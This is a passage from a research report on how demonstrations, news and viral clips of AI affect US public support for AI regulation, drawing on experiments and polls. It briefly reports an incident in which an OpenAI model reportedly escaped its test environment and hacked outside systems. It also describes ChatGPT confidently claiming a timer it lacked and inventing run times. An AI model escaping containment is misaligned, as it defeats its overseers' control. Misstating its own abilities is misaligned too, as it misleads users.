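Even if people partly believed a forecast, its effect on support for slowing AI might be too small to detect. In the illustration based on Bullock and colleagues' survey, support rises by 0.15 standard deviations for each standard deviation of perceived capability. At that rate, a text that raised perceived capability by 0.3 standard deviations would raise support by less than 0.05 standard deviations. Researchers would need around 8,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that increase.

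Menon and Zhang's result also fits other studies, which, according to UC Merced, have found that making people feel closer to a risk doesn't necessarily increase their support for policies to reduce it.

### Speeches and petitions

In *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested whether people changed their minds after reading about AI and whether they would act on what they had read. They surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in October and November 2024. A control group read nothing, and everyone else read one of three statements by an invented politician about automation and AI.

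- **Optimistic:** technology will raise productivity and create jobs, and the politician will promote it.
- **Pessimistic:** technology will worsen working conditions and destroy jobs, and the politician will protect workers.
- **Balanced:** the future is uncertain, and the politician will do some of both.

Participants then said whether politicians should intervene and gave arguments for their answer. They could also choose one of three Change.org petitions to sign, each matching one of the three statements. In the control group, 64% wanted intervention and 45% were willing to sign a petition. The table shows how many percentage points each statement added or subtracted.

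| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses | Willing to sign a petition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Optimistic | −2.6 | −2.9 | −3.0 |
| Balanced | +4.0 | +5.5 | −3.5 |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 | +12.1 | +0.8 (not significant) |

The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should do something, but it didn't clearly make people more willing to sign (95% interval about −1.7 to +3.3 points). The paper's subtitle says that politicizing AI reduces mobilization, which is true of the optimistic and balanced statements but not the pessimistic one.

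The optimistic statement also presented technology as powerful. A reader who believed it would expect AI to transform the economy, but the statement lowered demand for intervention. This matters for the complacency hypothesis because raising perceived capability might increase or reduce support for rules, depending on whether people expect the capability to help or hurt them.

All three statements slightly raised support, by similar amounts, for a category of policies that combined stronger regulation of AI and social media with breaking up large technology companies. A gloomy view of technology therefore can't explain the increase. People may just choose more policies from a list after a politician tells them the subject is important.

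The pessimistic statement also raised demand for intervention by different amounts in each country: 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the US and a statistically insignificant 2.7 in Germany. About two months later, Battiston and colleagues questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. A sample that size gave them roughly an 80% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original 6.7 points, so they could have missed a smaller one. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of Germany's government had also given people other things to think about.

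Across the whole sample, almost 43% of people said they intended to sign one of the petitions, but only around 3% did, or roughly one in 14 of those who had said they would. The polling company allowed the link only at the end of the survey, which probably reduced the number of signatures. Battiston and colleagues couldn't match signatures to the statements people had read, so the experiment doesn't show whether any statement affected whether people signed.

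### Showing AI at work

A video of AI doing a viewer's own job requires less trust than a forecast or speech about what AI can do. In an unpublished experiment by Anelli, Colantone and colleagues (2025), *What If You See It?*, workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. According to Battiston and colleagues, the videos affected support for an automation tax and for AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. Their brief description doesn't give the size or direction of the change.

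Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a capability demonstration, and it suggests that people can connect what they have seen AI do with rules on the technology itself. But an accountant who watches a model reconcile a set of accounts may want protection from competition and have no view on frontier safety rules.

Learning about AI's achievements may also affect trust. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) reports an experiment from March and April 2024 in which 1,491 US adults read about advances in language, medicine and dating. Half read about AI advances, including an algorithm that detects cervical cancer and what GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could do with text. The rest read about non-AI scientific advances in the same fields. People trusted the AI advances less in all three fields, with the smallest gap in medicine and the largest in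 dating. For the text on language, fear explained more of the gap than excitement, understanding or perceived benefit did.

Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust AI less tend to support slowing it down, so impressive news about AI could in principle raise support for rules by frightening people. But Nikolova and Angrisani didn't ask about policy. They also had no group that read nothing, so they can't tell whether the AI texts lowered trust or people already distrusted AI just as much.

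A trial at Cornell University may provide more evidence on support for regulation. In *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, Bottan and Preuss (2026) planned to show 1,500 people one of three videos in June 2026. One explains how technology can replace workers, another how it can make them more productive, and the control video covers an unrelated idea in economics. The outcomes include an index of support for AI-specific regulation. The trial's registry entry had no results by late October.

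The trial also tests the effect of question wording. Half the participants get questions that begin "Thinking about the advances in AI tools…", while the others get the same questions without that phrase. If the phrase alone changes people's answers, some of the effect that other experiments attribute to a forecast or speech may come from reminding people that AI exists. But the videos are about technology and work in general, so they will provide little evidence about what happens when people learn that AI is stronger than they thought.

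### Warnings of catastrophe

Explicit warnings about catastrophe can change opinions quickly. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) mainly examined whether it matters if writers describe AI in human terms. The researchers gave 97 Americans excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. One passage suggested that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons.

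After reading the excerpts, people took a more negative view of AI's effect on society. The data were about 147,000 times as likely if opinions had changed as if they hadn't. The results were inconclusive on whether people became more afraid of losing control of AI, and suggested little or no change in whether people expected AI to replace human workers.

People also became less confident that testing can make AI safe. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policy, but this loss of confidence could affect support for frontier safety rules that rely on testing. Someone who finishes a frightening article thinking that tests don't work may want a ban instead, or may decide that no law will help. A measure of support for "regulation" might not distinguish between these reactions.

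A live event had a similar effect on perceived risk. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for 13 minutes, then answered Kestin's questions and counterarguments for about 35 minutes. Among the 89 people who completed both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The share who strongly agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%.

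People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This pattern would fit a warning having its main effect the first time someone hears it, though the groups are tiny. The audience had also chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and there was no control group. Some people may have given higher answers because they had just spent an hour listening to one of the researchers.

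So people who pay attention to a warning about extinction can become more worried, but getting them to pay attention may be harder. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to find out which would be most likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Three messages covered each of six themes, which were jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

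The researchers used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four randomly selected messages and chose the most and least compelling. Each person saw each message about three times, which was enough to rank all 18 without asking anyone to sort the full list. Jobs ranked first as a theme, and children also scored highly. Weapons did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Most groups ranked existential risk last or second-last, but people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth.

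Warnings about extinction may still persuade people despite this result. The method measures which message people prefer, so one of the six themes had to come last even if all of them raised support for rules. Each theme also had only three messages, so a single bad one could lower its score a lot. Mental health would have scored about average without one line about an AI therapist.

People can also find a message compelling without acting on it. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own employment with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain. Similarly, Menon and Zhang's participants worried more about jobs without wanting new policies.

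Several of the researchers work for organisations that want the public to take AI risks more seriously. They argue that campaigns about jobs and children can create demand for measures against AI's larger dangers. They may be right, but their test didn't ask participants which rules they would support, and worry about teenagers and chatbots may lead only to laws on that subject. The messages about weapons, which are closer to the purpose of frontier safety rules, did better than those about extinction.

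### An incident that had already happened

In the summer of 2026, the message-testing company Engagious tested reactions to a warning and then to a real event, in two rounds of focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In a dial test, participants turn a dial while they listen to a message, so researchers can see which parts they like.

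In July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its closed test environment and hacked outside systems. Most participants hadn't heard about it, and many were horrified. People who might have dismissed catastrophic risks as scaremongering now found them plausible, and both liberals and conservatives found the new script convincing.

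One possible reason is that a warning's credibility depends on who gives it. A listener who suspects that Altman is advertising OpenAI's products can discount what he says about their dangers. That suspicion matters less when the listener hears about something a model has already done. People also don't have to imagine how AI might get out of control when they hear about a real incident, which may be why participants started comparing it to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *Terminator*.

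But the comparison is only suggestive. Focus groups are small, and their members influence one another. Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to the scripts, so the August groups may have been easier to persuade for some other reason. The scripts also differed in ways besides the incident. In August, Engagious acknowledged that the risks sounded like science fiction. It also dropped the claim that AI makes people dumber, which had been poorly received, and argued that AI is dehumanizing, which was received much better. Any of these changes could have made listeners more receptive.

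Support for rules also had little room to grow after the incident, because participants in July already backed all six policies that Engagious described, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Three were frontier safety rules: government tests of AI systems for risks, mandatory reports of worrying incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. The others were stronger export controls on AI chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centres.

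This is a problem for the complacency hypothesis, which assumes that people want strict rules because they see a serious danger. Many of these participants seem to have wanted a kill switch as an ordinary precaution, as they would on a table saw, even if they didn't expect an accident.

Conservatives accepted specific measures more readily than "more regulation" because they mistrusted bureaucracy. Polls that cover only regulation in general could therefore understate conservatives' support for testing or incident reports. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or that officials would enforce them badly.

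Search data also suggest that events get more attention than warnings. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the 2023 call for a pause and a statement by leading researchers about extinction. They rose in August 2025, after news reports linked suicides to chatbots. Other events that month could have caused the rise. But if the reports were the cause, harm from an ordinary consumer product was enough to interest people in rules, without a frontier model or a display of superhuman ability.

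### Worry, support and action

The table compares what each kind of information did to three different outcomes. For the incident, "worry" means finding catastrophic risks plausible.

| What people learned | Worry | Support for rules | Action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of job loss (UC Merced) | Rose | No change | Not measured |
| Pessimistic speech (Battiston and colleagues) | More people mentioned job losses | Rose for intervention in general | No clear change in willingness to sign |
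| Articles about catastrophe (Hou and colleagues) | Rose | Not measured | Not measured |
| Company leaders' warnings (Engagious) | Convinced liberals only | Already high | Not measured |
| A real incident (Engagious) | Convinced both sides | Already high | Not measured |

Nearly all the experiments changed how much people worried about AI, but support for rules changed much less, partly because most people already favoured them. When 64% of a control group want politicians to intervene, a message can win over at most the other 36%, who are probably the hardest to persuade.

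People who already agree might still come to care more about the issue, but none of these experiments asked participants to rank AI against issues such as rent or health care. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to a forecast, a leader's warning or a factual account of an incident, keeping the rest of the script identical, and asking a few weeks later which issues matter most to them.

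Battiston and colleagues analysed party leaders' Facebook posts from 2020 to 2025 and recent election programmes, and found that AI and automation featured very little in any of the three countries. They argue that parties had good reason to wait, because voters held moderate views and nobody knew who would gain or lose from the technology. Politicians may also have noticed that agreement is easy to get but of little use to them. A politician who gave the pessimistic speech could expect more listeners to agree that something should be done, but few if any extra signatures on a petition.

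## How news and viral clips shape the picture of AI

Outside experiments, people hear about AI through news reports, friends' stories and short videos rather than carefully worded statements. They often come across this material without looking for it. The half of American adults who don't use chatbots have few other sources of information about AI.

News coverage can change which issues people think are important, an effect called agenda-setting that Maxwell McCombs and Donald Shaw described in 1972. It can also change how people think about an issue, through the journalist's choice of facts, words and sources, which is called framing. If a month of front-page stories about AI led Denise, the hypothetical Ohio voter, to rank AI above the state of the roads, that would be agenda-setting. Whether she saw AI as a threat, a handy tool or a con would depend partly on how the stories framed it.

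So framing could affect the middle links of the complacency hypothesis, where people conclude that AI is weak and therefore harmless. Agenda-setting could affect the last link, because officials feel little pressure to act on an issue that few voters rank highly. Neither effect is automatic. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) note in *Disappointment or hype?* that readers rarely just adopt a newspaper's frame, and that their education, values and own experience limit its influence. Elite newspapers can also influence officials directly, though officials and companies supply many of those papers' stories.

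More news coverage of AI doesn't seem to be enough to make people care about AI rules. Vicsek and colleagues counted AI articles in three major US newspapers and found a peak in 2019, a decline, and then a surge in 2023 after ChatGPT came out. But Trippenbach and colleagues found that Google searches for "AI regulation" hardly rose that year. AI may have remained a minor subject even during the surge. AI articles made up 0.9% of the *New York Times*' output, according to a summary of *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*.

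### Useful, faulty and seldom dangerous

Worry about powerful AI appeared in newspapers long before chatbots. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes a study in which Fast and Horvitz examined 30 years of *New York Times* coverage and found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hopes for its use in areas such as health care.

Just before ChatGPT's release, though, danger was a small part of the coverage. Vicsek and colleagues studied 208 articles about AI published in the *New York Times*, *Washington Post* and *Wall Street Journal* between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded each article on 40 variables, including which benefits and drawbacks it mentioned.

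| What the article mentioned | Share of articles |
| --- | --- |
| AI that works well | 57% |
| AI's shortcomings | 53% |
| Economic benefits | 29% |
| Power, regulation or oversight | 27% |
| Crime, war or security threats | 10% |
| Unforeseen risks or runaway AI | 9% |

Of the articles, 46% focused mainly on benefits and 37% mainly on drawbacks. Only five mentioned mass job losses. Few hyped AI, and more described it as falling short of earlier promises. Journalists rarely used the word "superintelligence", and usually did so to criticise the idea.

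Nine in ten articles focused on the present. Vicsek and colleagues argue that readers who learn about AI's current limits and hear nothing about its future may assume that little will change. Anyone who assumed this would soon have been surprised, because ChatGPT came out five months after the period they studied. But 41% of the articles compared the present with the future, and most of those predicted that AI would improve. The main idea missing from the coverage was that better AI might be more dangerous.

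Coverage of AI since ChatGPT has been more cautious in North America than in some other places, but this has little to do with AI itself. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) used two language models to classify the tone and identify the moral of 8,924 articles about AI, published by 12 English-language outlets between January 2022 and September 2024. About 33% of the North American articles were negative, compared with 13% to 15% of those from China, India and the Middle East. However, about 41% of the North American outlets' articles on other subjects were negative. North American readers therefore see cautionary stories about AI alongside other news that is negative even more often, and may not conclude that AI is unusually dangerous.

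Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) studied which harms of AI appear in the news in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They collected 31,252 freely available articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Using a language model, they identified harms in 12,385 of the articles and sorted the harms into seven categories. In the US, 37% of articles covered social, economic or environmental harm, 31% covered malicious use, and 20% covered AI's safety, failures and limitations. These are almost certainly percentages of the articles that reported harm, since only 40% of the full sample did.

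The category for safety, failures and limitations combines stories about AI that is too unreliable to trust with stories about AI capable enough to cause a catastrophe. Allaham and colleagues found that left-wing US outlets concentrated on unreliability, such as ChatGPT's easily broken guardrails, while right-wing outlets concentrated on extinction and loss of control. They supported this with examples rather than counts, and only about 460 of the 7,893 US articles came from right-wing outlets.

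If left-wing outlets do run more stories about AI's incompetence, that is some evidence against the complacency hypothesis, under which such stories should reduce support for AI rules. Democrats probably read more of these outlets, but they are much more likely than Republicans to say that the government has done too little to regulate AI. Their general views on regulation could easily explain that, but any calming effect of the stories is too weak to close the gap between the parties.

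These two large studies end in the autumn of 2024, well before GPT-5. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports a manual analysis of 498 more recent articles about AI in Danish companies. Coders rated 47% positive and 32% neutral. Stories about companies adopting AI are probably more positive than AI news in general. The institute urged journalists to give more space to limitations and to companies that don't use AI.

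### When companies are the only source

Critics have long complained that journalists hype AI by repeating what companies say about it. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a review of 30 studies, most of which found that coverage was largely positive and had an economic slant. It also quotes the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who says news organisations hype AI in each boom without checking what they wrote decades ago.

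This criticism is strongest for articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product. In Vicsek and colleagues' data, benefits dominated 71% of those articles, compared with 12% of articles that quoted nobody with a stake. Part of this gap must come from the subject, since a journalist writing about a product launch will call the company and one writing about a wrongful arrest may not. Some journalists also emphasised costs even when they quoted only interested parties. This happened in 38% of such articles in the *New York Times*, compared with 7% in the *Wall Street Journal*.

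University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, however, describes an analysis of American, Dutch and Brazilian newspapers from June 2020 to September 2023, which found more critical coverage of AI than researchers had assumed. The analysis also found a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability". That theme might weaken support for rules, because a reader who thinks nobody can stop AI has little reason to ask the government to try.

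A newspaper that repeats a company's promises could also lower support for rules by persuading readers that powerful AI will help them, much as the optimistic politician's statement did in Battiston and colleagues' experiment.

### The ten-minute mile

The opposite complaint is that journalists and comedians hide AI's progress by mocking its mistakes. For example, Husk, a TikTok creator, posts videos of ChatGPT failing simple tasks. In one, he asks its voice mode to time his mile run and tells it to stop a few seconds later, and ChatGPT gives a time of more than ten minutes. When Husk tells it that it can admit it isn't able to time him, it sticks to its answer, as Landymore recounts in *Sam Altman Watches Awkwardly As He’s Shown Bizarre ChatGPT Issue*.

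Viewers of that exchange would not learn from it that voice mode ran on an old, weak model, or that it had no timer. Altman explained the missing timer in April 2026, when the podcast host Laurie Segall played him the clip. He called it a "known issue" and guessed that a fix would take another year. Husk then played Altman's explanation to ChatGPT, which replied that some voice models might lack a timer but that it had one. It then gave a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds for an almost instant mile, according to Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year Before ChatGPT Can Start a Timer*. Viewers of the second clip did hear the technical explanation, but as the set-up for a joke.

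The clips spread, though nobody has published a count of how many people saw them. Axios' *Why Husk is an influencer you should know* (2026) reports that Husk has more than 15 million TikTok likes across all his videos. It puts the second clip's interaction rate at around 225%, meaning that its likes, comments and shares added up to more than twice his number of followers. Most accounts of his size on Instagram get less than 1%. But one fan can like many videos, and a like doesn't show what the fan believes about AI.

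Similar clips have drawn millions of views. A video of a man failing to make ChatGPT count to a million got 5.6 million TikTok views in five days in August 2025, according to Know Your Meme's *ChatGPT Count To 1 Million*. The Daily Dot reported 3.5 million views for the most popular post from another account devoted to ChatGPT's voice glitches. Even if each of the 5.6 million views came from a different person, those viewers would equal less than 1% of the number of people who used ChatGPT each week at the time. News stories about the clips will have reached others.

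Axios summed up the comments under Husk's videos by quoting a viewer who, whenever they start to believe that AI will replace humans, sees a new video and is "instantly returned to reality". This is very close to the second link of the complacency hypothesis, but it also suggests that the effect wears off, since the viewer's belief keeps coming back. Axios complained that Husk's audience draws sweeping conclusions from narrow failures, but it was writing for executives who want their staff to use AI, and it offered no survey of what viewers had concluded.

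Landymore drew a different lesson from the same clip. He thought the worst part was ChatGPT's insistence that it was right, and asked why OpenAI let it accept a request it couldn't carry out. This is the distrust hypothesis, and it's a fair reading of the evidence. ChatGPT confidently claimed to have a timer when it didn't, which is a good reason not to rely on it. Viewers could learn little from the missing timer about how intelligent the model is, and almost nothing about the best AI.

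Viral clips of AI mistakes kept appearing after the technology improved. On 8 July, OpenAI released a new voice model that, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live*, could hand difficult questions to GPT-5.5, then its latest frontier model. Willison, who had tried it early, found it very impressive. A day after the release, Gizmodo's *OpenAI Just Can’t Beat This TikToker* reported that Husk had asked it how many times the letter E appears in "seventeen". The model answered two, but the correct answer is four. Gizmodo acknowledged that he wasn't testing any of the new features. The question also looks too easy to be handed to GPT-5.5, so the voice model probably answered it alone. If so, viewers again saw the weaker part of the system.

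After Google put AI summaries above its search results in 2024, many of the most viral screenshots of their mistakes were fake. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* confirmed that the summaries really had advised people to eat one to three rocks a day, an idea from the satirical site The Onion. Platformer thought the fakes hardly mattered, since this real answer made almost any fake one plausible. Google's response, *AI Overviews*, reported that fewer than one in seven million searches had produced a summary that broke the company's content policies. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so it isn't an error rate.

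Axios also claimed that people share clips of AI failing much faster than clips of AI succeeding, but it compared Husk with typical accounts of his size, not with people who post AI's successes. *Exploring Societal Concerns and Perceptions of AI* (2025) examined a wider range of AI videos and found that creative, entertaining and practical ones tended to get more views, while technical and future-oriented ones appealed to a niche audience. How entertaining a video is may matter more than whether the AI succeeds. Even then, frontier models would be at a disadvantage, because an hour of unattended programming is dull to watch.

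### Separating news from use

People who see more AI news also tend to use AI more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked people how much they had "heard, read, or seen" about AI, and the table shows the share who answered at least "a moderate amount".

| AI use in the past month | Spring 2026 | Summer 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46% | 53% |
| Light | 75% | 76% |
| Heavy | 95% | 91% |

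To separate the effect of news from the effect of use, researchers need people who use AI a lot but hear little about it, or the reverse. Only 9% of heavy users in the summer survey, about 43 people, had heard little or nothing about AI. After the adjustment for weighting, any percentage for that group would have a margin of error of around 19 points.

Non-users are more promising, because they split almost evenly between those who had heard a fair amount about AI (roughly 134) and those who hadn't (about 119). Annenberg could compare the two groups' views on regulation, but with a margin of about 16 points on the difference, only a large effect would show up. The question also covers more than news. It includes conversations with colleagues and TikTok videos, and some heavy users may have counted their own chats with ChatGPT as something they had "seen" about AI.

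Bullock and colleagues averaged two survey measures into a single score: how often people encountered AI systems and how often they encountered news or stories about AI. Their analysis could therefore control for overall exposure, but it couldn't show whether news about AI and chatbot use have different effects.

None of these content analyses matched the articles or clips that particular people saw with their later views on rules, so they show what was available to audiences but not how audiences responded to it. The German survey that Cremaschi and colleagues analysed comes a little closer to linking the two. People who were interested in AI and actively looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's planned rules, but this did not lead directly to more support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought the planned rules went far enough. But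 almost everyone in the survey already wanted legal requirements, so coverage had little room to raise support.

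## How public support and concern moved from 2022 to 2026

If weak AI products make people complacent, support for rules should fall as the products spread. About a third of American adults used chatbots in 2024, and about half do now. Polls from those years can show whether support fell, but only where a pollster repeated a question in the same words.

### Concern rose early and then levelled off

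Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) gives results from six polls. The 2021 question included a description of AI programs, so the table starts with the second poll, taken about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

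| Poll | More concerned | More excited | Events since the previous poll |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | ChatGPT |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | GPT-4, the call for a pause |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | Google's AI search summaries |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | First reasoning models |
| June 2026 | 52% | 9% | GPT-5's poor launch, Mythos |

Concern rose 14 points in less than eight months and has hardly moved since. The 2026 poll has a margin of error of 1.8 points, so if the 2025 poll was about as precise, the two-point rise between them could easily be chance. This pattern fits the argument that capable AI startles people only the first time they encounter it. ChatGPT startled people, but the much stronger models that followed did not raise the national figure further.

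Most of the people who became concerned in 2023 can't have done so by using ChatGPT, though. Gottfried and colleagues found that ChatGPT use has more than doubled since 2023, to 44% of adults, so fewer than 22% had used it then. For experience alone to explain the 14-point rise, about two-thirds of those users would have had to become more concerned. News and conversation must explain much of the rise.

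Support stayed flat after 2023, which is evidence against a large complacency effect, but there could still be a modest one. In the British experiment by Haslberger and colleagues, using ChatGPT lowered support for limits on AI by about eight points. If support fell by that much and stayed lower among the 16% of adults who took up chatbots between 2024 and 2026, national support would fall by only 1.3 points, which none of these polls could reliably detect.

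The average also combines opposite trends by age. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Adults under 30 are the most likely to use chatbots, so the complacency hypothesis would predict the reverse. Complacency might still explain the fall in the older group if many of them tried chatbots in those years and decided there was nothing to fear. To find out, Pew would have to compare users with non-users within that age group.

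Pew has also repeated a question that roughly measures how powerful people expect AI to become. In August 2024, 64% of adults thought AI would lead to fewer jobs in the US over the next 20 years, and by June 2026 71% did. The share who thought it wouldn't make much difference fell from 14% to 10%. If dealing with clumsy chatbots had persuaded people that AI is weak, that share should have grown. Some people may expect companies to replace workers with AI that does the job badly, but that belief seems unlikely to have spread while people were concluding that AI doesn't matter.

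Another pair of polls, taken before and after ChatGPT's release, measured support for regulation as well as worry. The MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation, and the Harris Poll questioned Americans in November 2022 and again after months of news about chatbots. Digital Trends' *Most people distrust AI and want regulation, says new survey* reports that the share who thought AI was "safe and secure" fell nine points to 39%, while the share who wanted government regulation rose three points to 85%. With about 2,000 people in each poll, the three-point rise would be barely larger than sampling error. Both changes are in the direction the distrust hypothesis predicts, but people's main worries were deepfakes (82%) and the use of AI in malware attacks (80%), neither of which is a complaint about AI working badly.

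None of these questions mentions frontier models. The Sentience Institute did mention them in the 2023 wave of its Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, the wave that Bullock and colleagues analysed. The institute reports that 69% of Americans supported a six-month pause in AI development and 64% supported a global ban on data centres large enough to train AI smarter than humans. That wave is a useful baseline for support for frontier safety rules, but measuring a trend would require later answers to the same questions.

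Polls by other organisations can't fill the gap. The Center Square reported that, in the first week of June 2026, 45% of registered voters thought there was "too little" regulation of AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, which started less than two weeks later, found 68%. About a fifth of the first poll's respondents chose none of the three main answers, compared with 1% of Annenberg's, but excluding these respondents still leaves a difference of 14 points, as large as the whole rise in Pew's measure of concern since 2022.

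Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, give a figure of 76% for October, eight points above Annenberg's in the summer. The difference does not by itself show a surge in the autumn, because the figures come from different surveys. The October survey is from the University of Southern California, whose journalism school shares the Annenberg name.

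### Before and after Mythos

The Annenberg Public Policy Center conducted its two surveys before and after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, on 7 April 2026. The first survey ended on 20 March. The second ran from 16 June to 19 July, ending two days before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The difference between the surveys should therefore include any lasting effect of Mythos on public opinion, but no effect of OpenAI's disclosure.

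| Answer | Spring | Summer | Change in points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The government has regulated AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 | −2.1 to +7.2 |
| The government has regulated AI too much | 8.2% | 8.3% | +0.1 | −2.8 to +2.9 |
| AI's impact on the US will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 | −7.2 to +2.4 |
| Oppose new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 | +6.9 to +16.6 |

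The first row is compatible with a small fall, no change or a rise of up to seven points. Answers from people who took part both times give a more precise estimate. Support in that group rose by 3.4 points, with an interval (−0.3 to +7.1) that just includes zero.

A jump of ten points after Mythos is therefore very unlikely, unless something else was lowering support at the same time. A smaller effect is still possible. The comparison of the same people had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about five points. In the illustration based on Bullock and colleagues' survey, support would rise by about that much if a demonstration raised everyone's perception of AI's capability by a full standard deviation. Mythos can't have changed perceptions nearly that much across the whole country.

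Many people may never have heard of the Mythos announcement. Annenberg didn't ask about Mythos by name, but the share of people who had heard, read or seen at least a moderate amount about AI went from 78% to 76%, and the share who had heard "a great deal" went from 27% to 23%. The surveys are therefore a fair test of whether the announcement changed public opinion overall, but they are poor evidence of how it affected those who followed it.

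The second survey also started ten weeks after the announcement, so people who were alarmed in April may have calmed down by June. Battiston and colleagues found that the politicians' statements they studied had no remaining effect after about two months.

Opposition to data centres rose by 12 points among Democrats and 15 among Republicans, which shows that opinion could move a long way in four months and that Annenberg's survey could detect it. That rise cannot be attributed to Mythos, because people can object to a data centre's noise or electricity use without having any view on what its computers can do. The small rise in support for regulation cannot be attributed to Mythos either, because no group of Americans lived through those months without Mythos to serve as a comparison. Even a clear rise could have come from the data-centre disputes or something else in the news.

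### More people make AI a priority

In 2026, the share of people who saw AI as a top issue grew much more than the share who wanted more regulation of it. Navigator Research asked people to choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on. In December 2025, 7% chose AI. That share rose to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October, the largest increase of any issue. Over the same ten months, the share who wanted more regulation of AI rose from 60% to 66%.

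The difference remains after accounting for the fact that a measure that starts at 60% has less room to rise than one that starts at 7%. Comparing odds, meaning the number of people who give an answer divided by the number who don't, allows for this. The odds of choosing AI as a priority became 3.5 times as high, while the odds of wanting more regulation became only 1.3 times as high, so a poll on support alone would have missed most of the change.

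Salience also rose unevenly, by four points in the eight months to August, a period that included Mythos, and then by ten points in the next two months. The faster rise followed OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face attack, but it also coincided with the end of an election campaign.

Even after its share tripled, AI was a second-rank issue. In October it was level with crime and taxes but far behind inflation (61%), the economy (44%) and health care (41%). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters in which AI came last of 13 issues, though half of the voters said it was moving too fast. Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against, had launched the organisation that commissioned the poll, so the sponsor had no obvious reason to want AI to rank last. The result is compatible with Navigator's September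 poll, in which AI got 16%. If people picked five issues at random from a list of 13, each issue would get 38%.

Far more people are uneasy about AI than rank it as their top issue. AP-NORC, the polling partnership of the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a similar share, 63%, in February, before Mythos. But 16% of Pew's respondents were "not sure", while nearly everyone in AP-NORC's poll chose a speed, so the similar results don't prove that opinion stayed the same.

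About eight in ten of AP-NORC's respondents wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority, with similar shares in both parties. But 39% trusted neither party on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. This gives politicians a reason to hesitate, because neither party starts with a clear advantage on the issue, but it also means that neither has yet lost the issue to the other.

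Politicians may also face more pressure than polls of all adults suggest. Verasight's *What Do American Voters Think About AI Regulation?* (2026) used voter files to check who had voted. In its April report, 59% of people who voted in 2024 wanted the government to regulate AI "significantly", compared with 50% of those who hadn't. Among primary voters, it was 71%. Primary voters choose the candidates, so they have outsized influence. But Verasight didn't ask how AI ranked against other issues, and a primary voter who wants significant regulation may choose a candidate for other reasons.

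### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins in November 2026. Whether AI contributed much to the result depends on which question one looks at.

| Question | Answer |
| --- | --- |
| Most important issue facing the country (NBC poll, October) | AI data centres: 3% |
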